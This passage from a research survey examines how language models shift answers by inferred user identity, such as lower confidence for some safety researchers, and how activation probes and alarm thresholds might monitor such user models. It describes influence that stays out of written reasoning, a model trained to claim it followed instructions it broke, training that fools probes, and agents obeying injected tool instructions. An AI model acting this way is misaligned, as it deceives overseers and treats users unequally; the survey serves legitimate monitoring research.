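The researchers chose four tasks where the user's identity should make no difference:

- Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma, then gave its confidence that it would really act that way.
- It estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question.
- It graded an AI's answer out of 10.
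- It responded to a request that might or might not be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes.

Each identity received about 100 items per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 the rest.

Well-known AI figures made little difference on average. Compared with members of the public, they lowered Claude's confidence in its own actions by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving the exam questions by 1.5 points and its grades by 0.11. Invented people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from the employer.

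Some individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts. Nothing suggests that these people sought special treatment, or that Anthropic intended it.

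The result on confidence is solid. With 100 questions, chance alone moves a person's average by about 0.45 points, and Askell's shift was nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for the public. The result on suspicion is weaker, because chance alone moves that average by about 2.8 points. The 7.3-point drop in suspicion is also an average of two runs with quite different results. Suspicion fell by 11 points with an email address Askell had published, but by only 3.3 with one the researchers made up. Well-known AI figures were refused outright about as often as members of the public.

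Averages can also hide a difference when shifts in opposite directions cancel, as they do in these results. In a group of 70, Askell's shift lowers average suspicion by 0.1 points and Bender's raises it by 0.2. The standard deviation between people shows the difference more clearly. After the researchers subtracted the effect of chance, it was about 1 point for suspicion among the public and more than 3 among well-known AI figures.

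### Twenty-four models

The researchers then compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary Gmail users on 24 models from six families. They repeated only the self-prediction and grading tasks and stated the user's identity in a plain system prompt.

Compared with the Gmail users, Askell's name lowered confidence in 22 models, significantly in 16. It lowered grades in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the answer was presented, and significantly in about half of the models. No model shifted significantly the other way. Newer models did not consistently show larger or smaller effects.

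A run with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gave similar results for confidence and grading but a different ranking of identities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, produced the largest shifts, and Askell came 45th. Angel Diaz, an invented employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research, came second, after coming 37th on Claude. An auditor therefore can't rely on a list of sensitive names built on one model when testing another.

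It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond these tasks, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that had shown it in a pilot. They dropped several that hadn't, including one about whether a transcript showed a model cheating on its task. The shifts they found are fairly harmless, and most of the answers were about hypothetical actions. The researchers worry more about what could follow, such as a model that behaves well for most people but manipulates a few powerful ones.

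### How rarely the reasoning mentioned the user

A language model searched Claude's reasoning for references to who the user was and found them in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers had taken these trials from the identities with the most extreme shifts, where an effect on the reasoning should have been easiest to see. A hand check suggested that the search missed few references. However, only a summary of Sonnet's reasoning is available, and it may leave out passing remarks about the user.

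Across the 24 models, most newer versions mentioned the user much less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%. Summaries can't fully explain the decline, because mentions also became rarer in the GLM and DeepSeek models, whose weights are public. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still changed their answers significantly for Askell, although their reasoning mentioned the user less than 2% of the time.

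The best evidence that a monitor can't rely on written reasoning is that most of the effect on confidence remains when reasoning is turned off. Without any reasoning, Sonnet 5 kept 80% to 83% of its average drop in confidence for well-known AI figures, and the drop for Askell stayed at about 5 points. Even a complete and honest transcript might therefore not reveal the effect.

Users whose expertise is stated produce different results from users with famous names. When the memory file described an invented employee as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning on and 1.7 points with it off. For some of these users, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in up to 25% of replies. A monitor of written reasoning tested on such users would therefore seem better at detecting the effect of a famous name than it is.

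### Whether activations would do better

The failure of written reasoning is a reason to try reading activations, but not evidence that reading them would work. A probe that recognised Askell would add nothing, because a simple search of the text can already find the user's name, though it can't show whether the name changed the answer.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a similar problem without varying the user. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a sentence attributing an answer to an expert. For cases where the model chose the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint in its reasoning, they tested whether probes could identify if the model would have chosen that answer anyway.

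Probes that read the model's activations before it began reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano reading the full reasoning, and probes that read them at the end of the reasoning did better. The early probes had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 when distinguishing answers that a hint would change from all other answers, including those where the model would ignore the hint. Probes can therefore detect influence that the reasoning leaves out, at least on questions with a fixed set of answers.

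The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5 nano had none. In Jiang and colleagues' study, training alone put text classifiers at least 17 points ahead of untrained judges, with no access to activations. A trained text classifier would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from using the model's activations.

The closest attempt to read user-dependent persuasion from activations comes from Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* They trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to detect the listener's personality, the persuader's strategy and whether the persuasion worked, then tested them on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one, the success probe correctly detected a refusal but then wrongly classified the closing "Have a nice day!" as agreement.

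Llama read these transcripts but did none of the persuading. Its activations can show what a reader infers about the listener, but not whether the persuader chose a tactic based on such an inference. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when applied to the model doing the persuading, but they did not try this.

GLM-5.2 would be a good model to study first, since its weights are public and it treats some identities differently. A researcher could use activation patching to find which activations carry the effect of Yudkowsky's name on the model's confidence. A probe trained on those activations might then detect when a name is affecting the answer. It would still work poorly on single conversations, because a drop of a few points in stated confidence is visible only across many answers.

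## What a monitor of user models would need in deployment

A chatbot that represents its user as a child should answer a medical question differently, so a monitor that flagged every inference about a user would mostly flag good advice. The harm depends on how the model uses the inference, as TalkTuner's answers about flights to Hawaii showed. Duszenko and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing sycophancy on science questions with known answers, where giving in to the user's wrong suggestion is always a mistake. Most requests for advice have no known correct answer, so a monitor needs evidence about the reply as well as a reading of the user model.

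### What to read, and where

The probe should predict what the model assumes about the user, not the user's real traits. It should be trained on natural conversations, because in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, probes trained on stated cues did little better than guessing on real chats. The probe also has to beat the kind of text baseline Garg recommends.

The best point at which to read a model's activations depends on what the monitor is looking for. An assumption about the user should be active at the end of the user's message, when the model is about to act on it. Agreement with the user can develop later. Duszenko and colleagues' probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt than at the sentence that committed the model to the user's wrong answer. In the 30 tokens they examined before that point, accuracy rose five to eight times as fast over the last five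 as over the first five. A monitor that checks only the prompt would therefore miss many cases, but waiting for the committing sentence leaves little time to intervene.

Most sentences in a model's reasoning don't commit it to anything, so a monitor mainly has to tell sycophantic sentences from neutral ones. The same probes did this with a balanced accuracy of 73% to 78%. If their error rate were the same for both kinds of sentence, they would wrongly flag about a quarter of the neutral ones.

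No layer works best for every model and target, so developers have to choose one using data that isn't in the final test. They also have to make sure they capture the right activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live traffic and two ways this can go wrong in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

vLLM processes many people's requests together, and the row of numbers that belongs to a particular person can change at every step. If the monitor loses track, it attaches one user's inferred income to somebody else. For some models, vLLM also delays adding a layer's update to the residual stream. Simple code that saves the layer's first output then gets the update alone. A probe trained on the residual stream would still return a probability, but it would be meaningless.

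### How often to read

Frequent readings give the monitor more chances to catch a problem and more chances to raise a false alarm. If each reading of a harmless conversation has a false alarm rate p, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading has a 5% false alarm rate and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 23% after five readings, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Readings from one conversation usually resemble each other, so the real figure may be lower. Keeping the chance for the whole conversation at 5% over twenty independent readings would require a false alarm rate of only 0.26% per reading.

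A safer method is to take the highest score from each of many harmless conversations and set the threshold using those scores. If the threshold is the highest score across m conversations, the chance that the true rate of false alarms exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Getting this chance below 5% takes at least 59 conversations for α = 5%, and at least 2,995 for α = 0.1%. These conversations also have to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on.

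A monitor can have a good AUC and still be unusable as an alarm, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would be impractical in deployment. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. With slightly fewer than the 40 cases Gao had required in advance, the exact detection rate is uncertain. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate on the same task, but produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

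### Three rules for raising an alarm

Earlier experiments suggest three rules. Researchers have tested parts of each, but none of those experiments tested a complete alarm with a threshold and a measured false positive rate.

| Alarm rule | What it needs | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The represented identity contradicts the stated one | A probe, and a classifier that finds statements of identity | How often the two conflict in conversations written for the test |
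| The model increasingly assumes the user wants validation, and also agrees more | A probe for the assumption, and a detector of agreement | Whether steering towards the assumption changes replies |
| The reply changes when an attribute is projected out | A direction to remove, and at least one more reply | How film recommendations change after the edit |

The first rule, suggested by Neplenbroek and colleagues' results, takes the least effort to apply and has the clearest meaning, because the user has supplied the right answer. But it misses users who have said nothing about themselves.

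The second rule, aimed at sycophancy, requires the model to agree with the user as well as assume that the user wants validation, because Kumar and colleagues' altered model made that assumption and yet flattered users least. The rule would still fire when someone wants reassurance about a decision that is right, so a second check has to test whether the agreement is justified. The monitor should also track related assumptions, such as that the user wants companionship, which can rise when the assumption of validation-seeking doesn't, as in Cheng and colleagues' simulations.

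The third rule tests most directly whether an assumption affects the reply, and it works for users who have stated nothing. The difficulty is that almost any edit changes a reply a little, and so does generating it twice. The system would have to compare the change with the average change caused by random edits of the same size:

excess change = d(original, attribute removed) − average d(original, random edit)

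Here d is the difference between two replies. For example, if removing gender replaces three of five recommended films and random edits replace one on average, the excess is two films. Even a large excess can mislead, because the edit itself can introduce a difference between groups, as it did in Lu and colleagues' test.

Because the third rule requires several extra replies, it makes more sense as a second check on conversations flagged by a rule that needs less compute. If the reply changes, a person or another language model still has to judge whether the attribute should have mattered.

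### What happens after an alarm

Khatri's library can run a probe *inline*, while the model is writing, so that the probe can stop the reply. It can also run a probe *asynchronously*, which only records results and doesn't slow the reply unless the operator chooses to wait for it. If an inline probe crashes or takes too long, the system can let the reply continue (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). On vLLM, waiting for a slow probe delays every reply in the same batch, and a stopped reply usually runs for at least one more token.

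Stopping a reply makes sense when it gives instructions for making a weapon, but it is a poor response to possible flattery, because a false alarm would cut off someone who was getting useful advice. An asynchronous probe that fails open is a better fit for flattery. It could send the conversation for a second check, after which the system might write a new reply or ask the user about the doubtful assumption. If the chatbot has assumed the user is a woman, for example, the user can easily confirm or correct that.

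Escalating suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them also allows a more sensitive first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute, then passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage, which was practical for a second check but would have been intolerable as a refusal rate.

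### A million conversations

Suppose that 0.5% of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these. The share of its alarms that are right depends heavily on the false positive rate f:

share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful and r is the share of those that the monitor catches.

| | f = 5% | f = 0.1% |
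|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 49,750 | 995 |
| Total flagged | 54,250 | 5,495 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | 8% | 82% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would read eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. If a second check kept 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones, 4,050 harmful and about 2,490 harmless conversations would remain, and 62% of the alarms would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both respond to the same emotional wording.

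The example's assumption that the monitor still catches 90% of cases at a low false positive rate is also optimistic. On two of Gao's other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

Even a monitor that is too unreliable for individual cases can estimate how common a problem is. If the flagged share is F, the harmful share is

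π = (F − f) / (r − f)

In the first column of the table, F is 5.425%, which gives (5.425 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.5%, the correct share. A company could compare this estimate between groups of users without anyone reading their conversations. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in f. If the true false positive rate were 5.2% and the company believed it was 5%, it would estimate a harmful share of 0.5% when the actual share was about 0.27%. A probe with a higher false positive rate for women than for men could therefore make the chatbot appear to treat them differently.

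### Probes that companies already run

Companies have built activation probes for live systems, but the best-documented ones don't target user models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes work that led Google DeepMind to put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe in shadow deployment, running it on real traffic without acting on the results. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes for a Japanese technology company's AI agents. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Reflection AI's model Beam and integrated it into the software that serves the model.

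| System | What the probe detects | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Over 10,000 times cheaper than language-model classifiers |
| Claude | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Whole system 40 times cheaper than a single large classifier |
| Rakuten's agents | Names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages | 10 to 500 times cheaper than language-model judges of similar accuracy |
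| Beam | Cyber misuse, in requests and in the model's actions | 0.6% lower output with 64 simultaneous users, plus one GPU |

None of these probes targets the model's inferences about a user's gender, age, class or wish for approval. Beam's comes closest, because it detects harmful intent that a user expresses in a request. Rakuten's detects personal information, but only what users have typed. It reads the activations of a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main one. That works for finding a phone number but would not work for monitoring the main model's user model, because it would show Llama's inferences about the user instead.

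The Gemini probes tended to fail on kinds of input absent from their training. After training on short prompts, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, and a more flexible probe missed 88%. The linear probe failed because averaging hides a few high scores among many low ones. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

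The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which reduced the misses on long prompts to 3%. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages. Another variant that looks for the highest score caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. A monitor of user models would face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, because a user might mention a bereavement once in a conversation that lasts for weeks.

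Rakuten didn't want to train on customers' personal information, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages. When tested on real messages, probes on the raw activations lost much more accuracy than probes on the simpler features from a sparse autoencoder. Developers of a user-model monitor would have the same reason to avoid training on real data, and the evidence from natural conversations suggests that their monitor would also lose accuracy on real users.

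A monitor of user models would need to distinguish a vulnerable customer's message from a reply that exploits it. The labelling method used by Alfano and colleagues would partly address this. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately, so that a harmful request did not make the model's refusal count as harmful. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using activations from that of training on more than a million labelled passages.

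Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an older system, which used only text classifiers, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. These rates suit requests about weapons, which are very rare. In the million conversations above, flagging 0.05% would produce 500 alarms. Even if every alarm were correct, the monitor would find only a tenth of the 5,000 harmful conversations.

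### Monitoring the assistant instead of its user model

A company worried about sycophancy could instead monitor the assistant's own behaviour, for example with *persona vectors*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these as directions for personality traits that researchers can extract automatically from a description of the trait. Researchers calculate them by subtracting averages, just as Karny and colleagues did for their display. Their sycophancy score was hard to trust, so anyone who uses a persona vector has to check its scores against actual replies.

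In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a more complete system that detects sycophancy in a model's written reasoning and steers against it. They used GPT-4o to find sycophantic and non-sycophantic passages at the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning, then trained probes on 4,000 examples made from these passages. In Qwen3 4B, the probes in the middle and later layers were over 80% accurate on similar examples.

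The monitor takes a reading after every few sentences, using the average activation over the most recent tokens. Probes at several layers each return a probability of sycophancy, which Hu and colleagues call the drift score. If the highest of these exceeds a threshold, the system sets the steering strength for the text that follows:

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × average drift score

For example, if the strength can range from 1 to 3 and the average score is 0.8, the strength is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The correction is therefore stronger when the problem appears larger, instead of distorting the whole reply equally.

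Hu and colleagues tested three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Averaged over types of hint, MONICA gave the most correct answers in six of nine combinations of model and question set. But higher accuracy did not always mean less sycophancy. On competition mathematics where the user suggested a wrong answer, MONICA had the highest accuracy of the five methods, at 44%, but also the highest share of answers that matched the suggestion, at 14%. Taking the majority of five answers from the model reduced that share to 5%, but required several times as much computation. These figures varied widely between models. They also measure answers after steering, so a company can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

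MONICA's probe has an advantage over a user-model probe because its target is closer to the harm and it doesn't need to infer anyone's gender or class. But it can't show why the model gives in to one user and not another, and it may miss flattery because it was trained on factual questions. A user-model probe could add information about which users the model treats differently.

Plain text classifiers are easier to maintain and work with any model, including one a company can use only through another company's servers. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers could detect many sales pitches that exploited a customer's worries. But a text classifier can't detect from a single conversation a difference that appears only when conversations are compared, such as career advice that would have changed if the user had mentioned another sport. An auditor can find such differences without activations by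 sending matched messages from invented users, but has to guess in advance which users to compare.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier often detected different problems, and that combining them worked better than either alone. For user models, it would be sensible to test the text classifier first and keep the probe only if it catches cases the classifier misses.

### Access, upkeep and training

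Reading a model's activations requires control of the computer that runs it. Outside researchers can run a monitor on models with public weights. For the leading closed models, only the developer and anyone it gives access can do so, which means users have to rely on a company to report on its own product. Running a small open model alongside, as Rakuten did, would not show how the closed model represents the user.

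A probe can also go out of date when its model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on two small models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

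Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all types of update, they had a drop of that size in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes related to refusal. At a 5% false positive rate, the typical personal information probe's detection rate fell by 14 percentage points after an update. Duan did not test probes for inferred traits, so it is unclear which group they would resemble.

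Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of their accuracy, which suggests the information was still there but had moved to a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by aligning the new activations with the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Repairing a probe with its old labels after a model update may not be enough for user models. Labels for whether a message contains a phone number stay correct because they don't depend on the model. But a user-model probe predicts what the model assumes about the user, and fine-tuning may change that. If the updated model no longer assumes nurses are women, the old label for a nurse's conversation is wrong. Developers would have to ask the new model follow-up questions to find its current assumptions, then test the probe against them. A new model with activations of a different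 size would need new probes.

A company with a working probe might train its chatbot to lower the probe's score, but this could make the probe unreliable. Suppose two numbers in the activations both encode the assumption that a customer is gullible, and the probe uses only the first. Training could push the first number to zero and leave the second unchanged. The score would fall, but the chatbot would still exploit gullible customers. Alfano and colleagues leave the use of probe scores in training as an open question.

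Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. Howe and Carroll trained a model towards a particular kind of answer, and it learned to argue that it was following instructions it had broken. A cautious developer would keep some probes and test conversations out of training, and check that lower scores go with better replies. People can also evade activation monitors.

### Privacy, and a chatbot that estimates age

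A monitor of user models creates a privacy problem that a monitor of cyberattacks mostly avoids. When a model infers something about a user while writing a reply, the inference normally leaves no separate record. If a probe reads the inference from the activations and the company saves the result, the company then has a record that this user is probably poor, religious or easily led.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that this rule also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner. The rule would very likely cover a monitor's saved reading that a user is probably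 gay or Muslim.

The law's list of special categories does not include gender, age, education or income, the attributes closest to those on TalkTuner's dashboard. They are still personal data when a company can link them to an identifiable person. It is less clear how the rules apply to an inference that exists only in the model's activations, although the chatbot may treat the user differently because of it.

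Operators can limit what they keep. Khatri's library records the size and format of activations instead of their values, and by default it removes the user's message from logs it sends to another server. But the probe's result can be more sensitive than the message, so the operator also has to decide whether to keep that result. For the contradiction rule, a system could record only that an alarm occurred, and not which gender the user stated or the model assumed.

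Saving less data from the monitor makes some audits impossible. To find out whether a chatbot gives women worse financial advice, an auditor needs to know in which conversations the model represented the user as a woman. One compromise is to calculate totals for each group and then delete the individual readings. The company could also show users their own readings, though even accurate readings made some participants in earlier studies uncomfortable.

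OpenAI already acts on inferences about its users' age. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI began moving people under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens with new safeguards*, the change is automatic for anyone who registered as underage or whom OpenAI detects to be under 18.

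This system is meant to find the user's real age, which a company can estimate from messages and account details without reading activations. A false positive immediately harms the user, because an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a restricted chatbot. A monitor of user models would instead check whether the chatbot represents the user as a child while it writes a reply. That representation may differ from the age on the account or the age the user has stated.
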